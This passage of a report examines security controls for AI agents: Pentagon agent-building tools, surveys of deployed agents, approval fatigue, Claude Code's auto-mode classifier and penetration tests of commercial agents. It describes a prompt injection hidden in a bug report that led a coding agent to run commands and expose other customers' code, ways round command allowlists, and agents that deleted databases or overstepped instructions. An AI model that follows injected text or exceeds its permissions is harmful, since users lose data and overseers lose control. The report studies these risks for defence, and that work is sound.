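However, an officer may not have time to check every plan these systems produce. In the second round, two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who needed one minute per plan would take five hours to check all 300. Even at the best system's 3 per cent failure rate from the later round, about nine of the 300 would be unworkable, and the officer wouldn't know which nine. In practice the software has to rank the plans and show only a few. The officer's approval then also depends on the ranking, so testers need to check whether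 it puts bad plans near the top.

The published percentages measure the validity of plans, not the security of the system that produces them. A plan can be tactically sound for the enemy positions in the database but disastrous if somebody has altered those positions. The percentages don't measure how a system would respond to planted data or a prompt injection, or whether a user could see intelligence above their clearance, which was the problem in NGC2.

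### Agents built by military staff

Military staff can now make their own agents without a contract or a programming team. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its site for commercial AI tools, in December 2025. On 10 March 2026, Google added Agent Designer, which Kelly (2026) describes in *Gemini for Government* as a way to build custom agents for unclassified work. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, the tool is available to all three million military and civilian personnel and requires no coding experience. An agent can carry out several steps and use various data sources, and its maker can share it with a team "for immediate deployment".

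By mid-April staff had built more than 103,000 agents and run them in over 1.1 million sessions, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). That is an average of about 11 sessions per agent in just under five weeks. A few popular agents may account for much of the use, so many of the others were probably experiments that somebody tried once or twice. The 103,000 figure is therefore a count of prototypes rather than of agents doing military work.

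Some of these prototypes have become official products. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has started to release agents made with the technology. An official there linked the demand for agents to the loss of experienced staff under the department's resignation programme. If so, the agents may be taking over work in the offices with the fewest people left to notice their mistakes.

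The most important access rule restricts the agents to unclassified networks. This keeps secrets away from tens of thousands of untested agents, but unclassified information can still be sensitive. One use the department suggests is turning images with "controlled unclassified information" into memos. This category covers unclassified material protected by law or policy, such as some personal and technical data. One goal of the January strategy is to bring GenAI.mil's models to all classification levels, so the restriction may not last for every tool.

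A shared builder is safer than a hackathon in one respect, because its operators can set limits on data, tools and logging once for every agent instead of relying on 100,000 teams to set their own. Someone who has never written code is unlikely to add an authorisation check, so the platform has to supply it. But a mistake in the platform's settings would affect every agent at once, much as missing database rules affected many of Lovable's apps.

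ChatGPT on GenAI.mil also lets staff make custom versions for unclassified work, according to the Air Force's Personnel Center. GenAI.mil had 1.5 million users by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). That month, Fortune (2026) reported that fewer than half of the department's employees were using the technology and that the quality of the resulting work was still in question. Both figures combine people who build agents with those who only ask a chatbot questions.

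### Can field testing replace earlier checks?

Supporters of fast prototyping argue that it makes military systems safer as well as more useful. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said at the end of the NGC2 exercise that the biggest risk to national security is "not moving fast enough". On this view, a system that spends years in review is out of date when it reaches soldiers, who meanwhile keep using older equipment that has its own faults. Hegseth's strategy is to put AI in operators' hands and collect feedback "within days not years".

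Ellis told Axios that if the Army had built all of NGC2 before scanning it for security problems, it would have had to take a complicated system apart, which "would take forever". This is a good argument for checking software in small pieces as it arrives, but it doesn't support letting pieces in unchecked, as the Army did with several applications in 2025.

Field tests find problems that reviewers at a desk can miss. An early version of the NGC2 tablet made soldiers enter long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. A reviewer might have approved this as a strong control, but soldiers under fire would have looked for ways around it. After commanders complained, the vendors changed the process so that soldiers log in once and further checks run in the background. The desert exercise also revealed lost connections and hardware that worked poorly in the heat.

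Soldiers who test a prototype mostly report what gets in their way. Access to too many files, a missing log or a quiet intruder doesn't stop them from doing their job, so they may never notice it. The official in charge of authorisation documented these faults in NGC2 about seven weeks after the Army announced the contract. Field testing would have been a poor substitute for that review, however many soldiers took part.

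The testing office's staff also worry that rushed programmes will deliver weapons with shortcomings nobody has recorded. Commanders have to know about a weakness before they can work around it, as some soldiers did in the desert by keeping a whiteboard map as a backup.

The two sides disagree less about how to test than about who can stop a release. In a separate review of weapons testing, GAO recommended involving testers when a programme first plans its purchases, testing in repeated rounds, and getting regular input from users. All three practices are compatible with fast development. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of that review's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Chiulli's review didn't stop NGC2, but because of it the Army and its vendors had to account for specific faults while the system was still with its first test units. Under the 2026 strategy, a programme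 that found such a review too slow could ask the Barrier Removal Board to waive it, unless a law required it.

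## Which controls do deployed agents have, and do they keep working?

Most deployed agents that their builders have described work within tight limits. They take only a few steps, some cannot change anything themselves, and a person usually checks the result. Popular open-source agents also tend to include approval steps and sandboxes. Whether these controls keep working is less certain, especially for approval. In one large experiment, people approving a coding agent's commands stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands.

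### What builders report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and an online survey of people who build agents. The interviews, held between April and November 2025, covered 20 teams with deployed agents, 14 in production and six in pilots. The survey received 306 responses, 86 of them about deployed agents. Every question was optional, so most results are based on far fewer answers than these totals.

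| Finding for deployed agents | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Agent takes fewer than 5 steps | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| A second model checks the output | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| Agent retrieves confidential or sensitive data | 69% | 29 survey answers |
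| Main users are the organisation's own employees | 52% | 67 survey answers |
| Agent follows a workflow set out in advance | 80% | 20 interview cases |
| Team has no benchmark | 75% | 20 interview cases |

The researchers work at universities, IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Companies that sell AI services, including Amazon and Google, supported the study with gifts. The researchers found many participants through professional contacts and events. Only five of the 20 interview cases came from startups, so the study is a better guide to established companies than to what happens to hackathon projects.

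The 68 per cent figure describes how long agents run, not how long they are allowed to run. An agent that answers an employee's question after four database searches counts as a short run even if nothing would have stopped it at 40. The interviewed teams do set limits, partly because agents' plans are unpredictable and partly to keep response times down.

The 74 per cent covers any expert, operator or user who checks whether the agent's output is correct, so it doesn't give the share of agents with an approval step either. At one company, engineers decide whether to carry out the agent's recommendations, which is full approval. A specialist who marks sample answers before launch also counts, but can't stop anything the agent does later. The figure is also imprecise, because with 31 answers even a random sample would leave the true share anywhere between about 57 and 86 per cent.

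Fifteen of the 20 teams in this study had no benchmark (a prepared set of tasks with expected results) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. The lack of a benchmark makes it harder to tell whether a control still works after a change. Pan and colleagues report that a new model can break an agent built around an old one, and that some teams therefore keep old models running. A team without a benchmark may not notice that the new model fails to follow an instruction the old one followed.

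### How the interviewed teams limit their agents

Six of the interviewed teams give their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in live systems and proposes a plan, which engineers carry out. Three teams use a sandbox or a simulated environment. One of their agents updates old code and tests its changes in a copy of the system, and the changes reach the real code only after automated checks. Another team has its agent call a layer of simplified functions instead of calling the company's production tools directly. One team gives its agent the same permissions as the person using it.

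Most of these controls are the better kind, which work even when the model makes a mistake. Read-only access to the live database would have prevented the deletions at Replit and PocketOS. But read-only access does not keep data confidential, and most agents in the survey retrieve confidential data. The teams that discussed privacy relied on contracts that forbid the model's provider from training on their data. These contracts do not stop the agent from showing one customer's records to another.

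Brandel recommended matching an agent's permissions to its user's after breaking into startups' agents. Only one of the 20 teams described doing this, and that team found it difficult. Its agent could get around the restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

The four measures account for at most 11 of the 20 teams. The others may have had controls that they didn't mention, since the interviews covered 11 topics in 30 to 90 minutes and security was only part of one topic. Pan and colleagues conclude that builders put correctness ahead of security. The interviews support this, but the survey is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers cite the low rank of "compliance and user trust" among builders' difficulties, but the survey listed defence against manipulation under "system integration and validation", which ranked higher.

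Some of these limits may last only as long as the product stays small. Several teams released their agents to employees first because mistakes there do less damage and someone nearby can correct them. An agent loses that protection when it moves to outside customers, even if nobody changes its code. Read-only access can also be harder to keep once customers want the agent to fix the faults it finds.

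### Deployed agents and prototypes compared

Pan and colleagues also analysed all the survey responses, including those about prototypes, research projects and retired systems. Agents in this full sample ran for more steps before a person intervened than the deployed agents did. Those that were not deployed were more likely to run for tens of steps or to have no explicit limit. But the full sample has only 89 answers on this question, and 60 are about deployed agents, so the difference comes from 29 systems.

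Builders of 12 of the 31 deployed agents (39 per cent) had compared the agent with an alternative, such as ordinary software or human staff. Builders of 4 of the 16 other agents had done so, making 34 per cent of the full sample. The gap between the two groups could easily be chance. People checked the output of deployed agents somewhat more often, and automatic checks were relatively less common.

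Pan and colleagues interpret the difference in steps as evidence that teams experiment with autonomy and then restrict it on the way to production. This is plausible, but the survey covered each agent only once, so it can't rule out that prototypes with short runs were more likely to reach users. The two groups may also do different work. For example, a research project that tests how long an agent can run alone was probably never going to become an assistant for insurance claims.

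A single survey also can't show whether a control stayed in place after launch. If a team started with a limit of five steps and has since raised it to 50, the survey records only the 50. It would also miss an approval step that the team removed because customers complained. The deployed group excludes agents that companies have withdrawn, some perhaps because a control failed.

The numbers are probably also out of date. Many of the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and current models can work for much longer without help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest one in a thousand uninterrupted runs of its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though the typical run still lasted about 45 seconds.

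The same report includes another estimate of how common controls are. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67 per cent) than in the simplest (87 per cent). These are shares of calls, not of agents, so one busy coding agent can count for more than hundreds of agents that make few calls. Anthropic also can't see controls in its customers' own systems, and could not check the classifications by reading the underlying data.

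### What 157 open-source projects contain

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) looked for controls in the code, settings, documentation and tests of 157 open-source agent projects, rather than asking their builders. Each project had at least 100 stars on GitHub in May 2026.

In 152 of the projects, the agent had several ways to take the same kind of action. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, can act through shell commands, file tools, a browser and MCP servers. Requiring approval for the file tool achieves little if the agent can delete the same file with a shell command that needs no approval.

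| What the project contains | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or authorisation controls | 142 of 152 | 93% |
| Sandboxing or other isolation | 106 of 152 | 70% |
| Rules about permitted actions | 101 of 152 | 66% |
| Ordinary software tests | 137 of 157 | 87% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 of 157 | 61% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or attack exercises | 78 of 157 | 50% |
| Prompt-injection or other adversarial tests | 8 of 157 | 5% |

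The 93 per cent is less reassuring than it looks because the category includes any explicit permission for a powerful action or for access to sensitive data. Cherry Studio, for example, qualifies partly because programs must present a credential before using some of its functions, which is a useful check but involves no human approval. A project also counts if it controls one route but not another. The figure therefore can't be compared with the results from the Warsaw hackathon, where SplxAI's scanner checked for guardrails and did not count approval.

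Even by this generous count, 45 of the 148 projects in which the model can run commands on the host computer have no sandbox. In HexStrike AI, a security tool, a request can reach the machine's command shell without a login. Dai and colleagues describe such cases as needing review rather than as confirmed flaws, because they did not attack the projects.

Tests help keep controls in place. If a programmer accidentally removes an approval check, the agent still works and ordinary tests may all pass, so Dai and colleagues recommend tests that fail when a required control is missing. Browser Use, which lets agents operate a web browser, has good tests that check that the agent can't open prohibited sites, even through a disguised address, and that passwords don't reach the model. But the researchers found no test of whether instructions hidden in a web page can redirect the agent.

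The researchers identified 45 projects in which text from outside could influence a later action, and 44 of them (97.8 per cent) had no prompt-injection or adversarial tests. The study covers only public code, so some teams may test this privately.

A control in the code may be switched off in practice or may not work, and Dai and colleagues warn against reading their counts as measurements of effectiveness. They also looked for popular projects, which have more contributors and more outsiders reporting faults than a typical prototype, so the figures for agents that small teams build in a weekend are probably lower. Like the survey, the study captures one moment, although researchers could use the projects' public histories to see when developers added each control and whether anyone later removed it.

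### Do people keep reading what they approve?

Claude Code used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent by August 2026. Most of the commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, so they evidently do object to some of what Claude proposes, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

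Anthropic tested whether people would notice a harmful request by having a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

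Real developers may do better than these testers, who worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic, which used the results to justify replacing these requests, doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the drop after 50 requests may partly reflect that testers who click through that many are less attentive to begin with. Still, developers who caught dangerous commands four times as often as these testers would miss almost half of them.

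A smaller experiment found that approval worked much better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on a model to review them, and the third set rules in advance. Yan's figures imply that the people who reviewed each action themselves blocked about 60 per cent of the overreach, compared with 54 per cent for the model and 40 per cent for the rules.

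The two experiments differ in many ways, so no single explanation is certain. Yan's participants saw at most 18 requests, written in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were worth refusing. A Claude Code user may see hundreds of harmless technical commands before a bad one. People may well pay more attention when requests are rare, readable and often wrong.

Yan's results also show why rules set in advance can fail to prevent unwanted actions. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, a human had approved 133. A "never" rule would have stopped them, but it would also have blocked some actions that the task required.

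### Attention over months

Both experiments measured attention within a single session. The best evidence on attention over months comes from code review, in which a person reads a proposed change before it becomes part of a project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by coding agents. Their 11,429 reviews covered about seven months of 2025.

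Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. Their comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

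Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people check less after many uneventful reviews. They acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. To separate the two explanations, they tested whether approval rose with a reviewer's experience or with the calendar date, and found that experience mattered more. This is weak evidence, because reviewers gain experience as the months pass, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. About half of the reviewers became more approving, while 28 per cent became less so.

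Even the experienced reviewers approved well under half of the changes, compared with 97 per cent of commands in Claude Code. This suggests that people review finished work more carefully than a request to run one command.

Other users turn approval off. According to Anthropic, 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions in 2026 started in a mode that skips all permission requests. About 48 per cent of command-line users had a standing rule that let the agent run any shell command, or any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. A study of the code would still record an approval step in all these cases.

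*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a user who accepts a routine-looking request to run a setup script approves whatever code the script contains. The reports can't show how often agents cause harm, because people rarely report runs in which nothing went wrong.

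Users may have had few good alternatives to constant permission requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the only alternative they tended to offer was AI guardrails, which users could not always control.

### How many harmful actions get through: an invented example

Suppose a startup's agent asks for approval 1,000 times a month, and ten of the requests are harmful. An attentive reviewer stops six of them. A few months later the same reviewer, tired of the requests, stops two, so eight harmful actions get through instead of four.

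The startup could instead use a filter that sends the reviewer only the 20 riskiest requests and lets the rest proceed. If the filter sends the reviewer a share *s* of the harmful actions and the reviewer stops a share *c* of those, the share of harmful actions that gets through is 1 − *s* × *c*.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests the reviewer sees | Share the reviewer stops | Harmful actions that get through |
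|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 requests, attentive reviewer | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| All 1,000 requests, tired reviewer | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| 20 requests, good filter | 8 | 60% | 5.2 |
| 20 requests, poor filter | 4 | 60% | 7.6 |

Asking for approval less often is better here than relying on a tired reviewer, but with the poor filter it gains almost nothing. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument with a mathematical model, in which a system that asks for approval 500 times a day can be less safe than one that asks five times. The paper did not test this on people, so the right number of requests is still unknown.

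Fatigue also does more damage when the reviewer was careful at first. With the rates from Anthropic's experiment, where the share caught falls from 17 per cent to 5, the number that gets through rises only from 8.3 to 9.5 out of ten, because the reviewer was catching so few to begin with.

The team might not notice the decline, because if the reviewer refuses only harmful requests, the acceptance rate rises from 99.4 to just 99.8 per cent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether users disagree with an agent less often over time, but a fall from six refusals a month to two could also be luck. A more direct method is to plant a fake dangerous request occasionally, as Anthropic did in its experiment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also proposes rotating people between tasks, which is hard in a startup with three employees.

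### Monitoring instead of approval

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approval more often than new users, but also interrupted it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for those with about 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in around 9 per cent of its turns, and new users in 5 per cent. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users still oversee the agent by watching its work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step.

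This is a reasonable way to supervise a capable agent, and probably a better use of attention than clicking "approve" hundreds of times. However, interruptions would rise somewhat even if users paid no more attention than before, because users who no longer approve each action can't refuse a bad one and have to interrupt instead. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Some of these interruptions may have prevented harm, but the figures don't show how many.

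*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers experienced in using coding agents, held in July and August 2025. The researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the participants. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent while it was working. Most never chose to look at its reasoning. They gave their agents fairly small tasks, so there was less to watch than in the long runs that are now common.

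The developers took shortcuts in their reviews. Some assumed the agent had followed its plan, so they checked the plan instead of the code. Others skimmed the changes or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One had added a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and judged that the lines "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary when there is more work than anyone can read. The shortcuts are still a security risk, because code that passes its tests can be insecure, as it often was in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

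Developers checked agents' work least closely when building prototypes. One who often builds them said that for a demo, "I'm okay with letting the agent just run wild." Another, working on software that other teams depend on, read and approved every line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a later study of software practitioners, also found that oversight varied with risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure. Lighter checking is sensible for a throwaway demo, but it becomes a problem when the demo gets users, because the developer hasn't reviewed the code as carefully as they would for a real product.

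Monitoring also comes too late for some actions. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. But a developer can usually undo a bad file edit by restoring a saved version, so it makes sense to let agents make reversible changes freely and to require approval for the rest. This might not take many requests, since only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible. Someone still has to identify those calls correctly, and PocketOS's founder would probably have classed deletions at Railway as reversible, because customers could undo them on its website.

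### Replacing the human reviewer

Anthropic has largely stopped requiring step-by-step approval by default. On 14 August 2026 it began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans for individuals and small teams. In this mode a second model, the classifier, allows or blocks each risky action. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

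Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that an attacker's text is less likely to mislead it. The classifier doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, or the agent's own explanations, which might lead it to classify a dangerous step as safe.

The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. The testers stopped only six of the commands it had allowed, so also requiring their approval would have raised the share blocked to just under 90 per cent. The evidence is weaker for genuine mistakes. An earlier version missed about nine (17 per cent) of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean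 up a proposed code change doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

Auto mode also did better in data from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval. The comparison carries a large caveat because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

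Anthropic says auto mode is not a "replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Auto mode's classifier also protects only the developer using Claude Code. If that developer builds a customer-service agent, the agent doesn't inherit auto mode, and its users depend on whatever approval step the team wrote.

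## How do a prototype's early design choices shape the deployed system?

Early design choices are hardest to change once other parts of the system depend on them. A team can add a log or a spending limit to almost any agent in an afternoon, but withdrawing an administrator password that a dozen tools use may take weeks. There is only weak evidence of how often early choices last into the deployed system, and some of it suggests that teams do replace parts of their prototypes before release.

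### Choices that are cheap on the first day

An agent needs a login for its database. The quickest option is the developer's own administrator login, because it works for every query. Each new tool then relies on it. If the team later wants to restrict the agent to one customer's data, it has to pass that customer's identity to every tool, and the early tools may have no way to receive it. The logs are also less useful, since they show that the agent's account read a record but not on whose behalf.

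In the simplest design, one model reads a stranger's email and can also call every tool. The team can put a filter in front of the model later, but filters miss some attacks. A more reliable solution is to prevent the model that reads outside text from calling the powerful tools. That requires redesigning the agent, and often dropping features that customers already use.

A prototype may keep everybody's data in one table, one folder or one shared memory of past conversations. Adding an ownership rule is simple if each record names its owner. Otherwise the team has to work out who owns every old record, and some records, such as a summary of several customers' complaints, have no single owner. The US Army had this problem on a larger scale with NGC2, where it had to label the data before it could restrict who saw what.

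The agent framework supplies the defaults, and the team writes its tools and tests to fit the framework, so replacing it means rewriting some of those tools and tests. Safer defaults in a new version don't help a team that stays on the old version to keep its agent stable.

Some prototypes send every action through one function, while in others each tool contacts outside services in its own way. With a single function, the team can log, limit or block all actions by changing one piece of code. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) point out in *guardscope* that a gateway added later checks only the actions that pass through it.

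### An invented example: a support agent for 1,000 customers

Suppose a startup builds an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and issues refunds. The company has 1,000 customers, and its database holds 25 records for each: a profile, four orders and 20 past messages. The average order cost $40.

The demo version uses one administrator login for the database and one key for the payment service. With per-customer authorisation, ordinary code identifies the customer the agent is dealing with and lets the tools reach only that customer's records and orders. The table also includes a compromise, in which the agent still has one login for everybody but can read the database without being able to change it.

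| Arrangement | Records one bad request can read | Records it can change | Orders it can refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared administrator login | 25,000 | 25,000 | 4,000 ($160,000) |
| Shared read-only login, same payment key | 25,000 | 0 | 4,000 ($160,000) |
| Per-customer authorisation | 25 | 25 | 4 ($160) |

Per-customer authorisation reduces the damage from a successful prompt injection by a factor of 1,000, though it doesn't make the injection less likely to succeed. With the read-only login, one bad request could still refund every order.

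The 25 records are safe from strangers only if the code identifies the customer correctly. People can forge the sender's address on an email, so the address alone doesn't prove who sent it. The startup could have the agent reply only to the address on file, so that a forger never sees the answer, and require a login before any refund. A genuine customer could still talk the agent into refunding all four of their orders. Authorisation can't prevent that, because the customer is entitled to ask for refunds, so the startup also needs a refund limit or an approval step.

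Now suppose the startup launches with the administrator login and decides a year later to fix it. By then the agent has 12 tools, nine of which read or change customer data spread over six tables. Three scheduled jobs, such as a nightly summary of complaints, run under the administrator login with no customer present. A search index holds the text of everybody's past emails.

| What has to change | If each tool opens its own connection | If all tools share one function |
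|---|---|---|
| Code that reads or changes customer data | 9 | 1 |
| Tables that need an ownership rule | 6 | 6 |
| Scheduled jobs that need their own login | 3 | 3 |
| Search index that mixes customers' emails | 1 | 1 |
| Administrator login to withdraw | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

On the first day, the same change would have affected four places: the agent's one tool, its two tables and the login. The later changes are also harder. The nightly summary needs messages from all customers, so the team can't give it one customer's permissions. It needs a separate login that can read messages but not payment details.

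The order of the work matters too. If the team keeps the administrator login and adds a check to each of the nine tools, any tool it forgets can still reach all 25,000 records. If it has a 95 per cent chance of getting each tool right, independently of the others, its chance of getting all nine right is 0.95⁹, or about 63 per cent. More than a third of such teams would leave a gap, and they might not notice because the tool would still work. If the team instead puts the ownership rules in the database and withdraws the administrator login, a forgotten tool stops working, which annoys customers but doesn't expose their data. Moltbook's team closed its tables a few at a time and needed four rounds of fixes.

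### Do early choices carry through to production?

The survey of agent builders by Pan and colleagues gives some evidence that a prototype's early design choices shape the deployed system. About 61 per cent of the deployed agents used an outside framework, and the share was almost the same when the researchers included prototypes, research projects and retired systems. They conclude that teams decide early whether to use a framework. The types of data agents handled were also very similar in both groups. Pan and colleagues suggest that teams set up their data handling during prototyping and carry it into production "with incremental hardening".

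This is weak evidence, mainly because the groups overlap. Of the 43 answers to the framework question, 29 were about deployed agents and only 14 were about other systems. If those 14 systems had used frameworks 20 percentage points less often than the deployed agents, the overall share would have been less than 7 points below the share for deployed agents. With so few answers, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

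Equal shares also don't show that individual teams kept their early choices. If ten teams dropped a framework on the way to production and ten others adopted one, the share would stay the same. The data question also covered only the kinds of data an agent takes in, such as database records or live user input, and a team can change who may read those sources without changing the sources themselves.

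Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 ran their own code with direct calls to the model, and only three used an outside framework. Two teams had built their prototypes with frameworks such as CrewAI but switched to their own code for production, to depend less on outside code. Teams also wrote custom code because it fitted their company's systems better and because some security policies prohibited certain libraries. Most of the interviewed teams worked at established companies, which can rewrite a prototype more easily than a startup with three employees can.

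Several teams also said that an agent's basic loop is simple to write. If so, the framework is probably one of the easier early choices to reverse, because replacing the loop doesn't require working out who owns 25,000 old records. But a rewrite improves security only if the team also changes the permissions, because the new loop can still use the old administrator login.

The survey shows that the features of the support-agent example are common. Of the 29 deployed agents for which it has answers about data, 26 took in information from databases and 19 took in live input from users, so at least 16 did both. The survey doesn't show how many of these agents also had tools that could do serious damage, or how many limited each user to their own data.

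Teams may also be adding controls to the agent's instructions because these are the easiest part to change. A new line of text doesn't require changes to any tool or table. Four of 33 deployed agents had instructions longer than 10,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of a long magazine article. According to the interviews, such instructions often grow as teams add guardrails, exceptions and company policies. But a model can easily fail to follow an instruction, as Lemkin found when Replit's agent deleted a database during a code freeze.

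### Two penetration tests of commercial agents

In a penetration test, security experts attack a system with its owner's permission. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe two such tests, carried out in 2025 on proprietary agent products they don't name. The researchers work at IBM, which sells both AI agents and security services. Two cases are too few to show how common the faults they found are. The cases are useful mainly because the researchers saw the code and afterwards asked the developers what protection they had thought was in place.

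One product was an assistant that helps programmers fix bugs in GitHub projects. When a programmer attached a special tag to a bug report, the agent read the report, examined a copy of the project and suggested a fix. Anyone allowed to file a report could therefore write text that the agent would read, and the agent could run shell commands. An attacker could hide instructions in a link with no visible text, so that the agent received them but the report looked harmless to the programmer.

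The developers restricted the tool to a list of commands that the agent often used in benchmark tests, leaving out those they considered dangerous. The list had to serve as a security barrier, even though they had chosen its commands largely to help the agent do well in tests. Two of the permitted commands had little-known features that could start any other program. The developers blocked one such feature but missed another that did nearly the same thing.

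The earlier decision about storage had given the agent's container access to cloud storage that held copies of other subscribers' projects. Once the testers could run their own programs, a fault in the handling of one bug report exposed code from unrelated customers, much as one email could expose all 1,000 customers in the invented example.

The developers' answers show that they assumed the tag was consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent", although the programmer couldn't see the hidden instructions. They also trusted the company's cloud systems because other applications had run there safely, but those applications performed a fixed set of functions, whereas the agent could write and run new code. The monitoring software didn't raise an alarm because the commands came from a trusted internal service.

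The second product let customers build and publish their own chatbot agents. Its developers treated it as a playground and imposed few restrictions, expecting customers to add safeguards before using an agent in production. But customers could publish an agent to a public web address directly from the playground. The testers could run any Python code on the company's machines, connect to outside servers, and find files left over from earlier sessions. Customers could hardly have fixed these problems, since they didn't control the machines.

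Each team left out a control for a plausible reason that depended on somebody else providing it. This could happen without a rushed prototype, so the tests don't prove that early haste caused the faults. They do show that a company's formal review process doesn't reliably catch them. Eykholt and colleagues recommend isolating any code the agent runs, basing access on the user and the task, checking inputs and outputs, and logging both the agent's steps and its effects on the machine.

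They also write that companies often take inspiration from open-source agents such as OpenClaw or fork them, which means copying the code and developing it separately. If so, an open-source prototype's choices could end up in many commercial products, and a later fix to the original wouldn't reach the copies automatically. The researchers give no figures for how often this happens. The bug-fixing assistant's file tools resembled those of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, but that doesn't prove they were copied. Wholesale forks may be less common than borrowed ideas, since 17 of the teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews had custom code.

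### How MCP gained its authorisation rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a clearer case of a design that spread before its access controls were ready, because its versions are dated. The first version, dated 5 November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to MCP's origins as a tool for connecting programs on one computer. Not requiring authentication was reasonable for a server that only its owner could reach.

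Less than five months later, on 26 March 2025, the Model Context Protocol project added an authorisation framework based on the OAuth standard. Authorisation is "OPTIONAL" in this version, and remote servers that support it "SHOULD" follow the framework's rules, although Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory from this version on. Local servers are meant to take their credentials from the computer they run on. This works well for a prototype on a laptop, but if the team later puts the same server online without changing it, everyone who connects may be using the developer's credentials.

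The next revision, on 18 June 2025, moved the job of logging users in to a separate authorisation server. According to Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist, this means MCP servers no longer have to issue access tokens (temporary credentials). The revision also requires the software connecting agents to servers to specify which server a token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain a token meant for another (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The 25 November 2025 revision added a way for agents to request further permissions as they need them (Model Context Protocol, 2025), so an agent can start with little access instead of asking for everything at the beginning.

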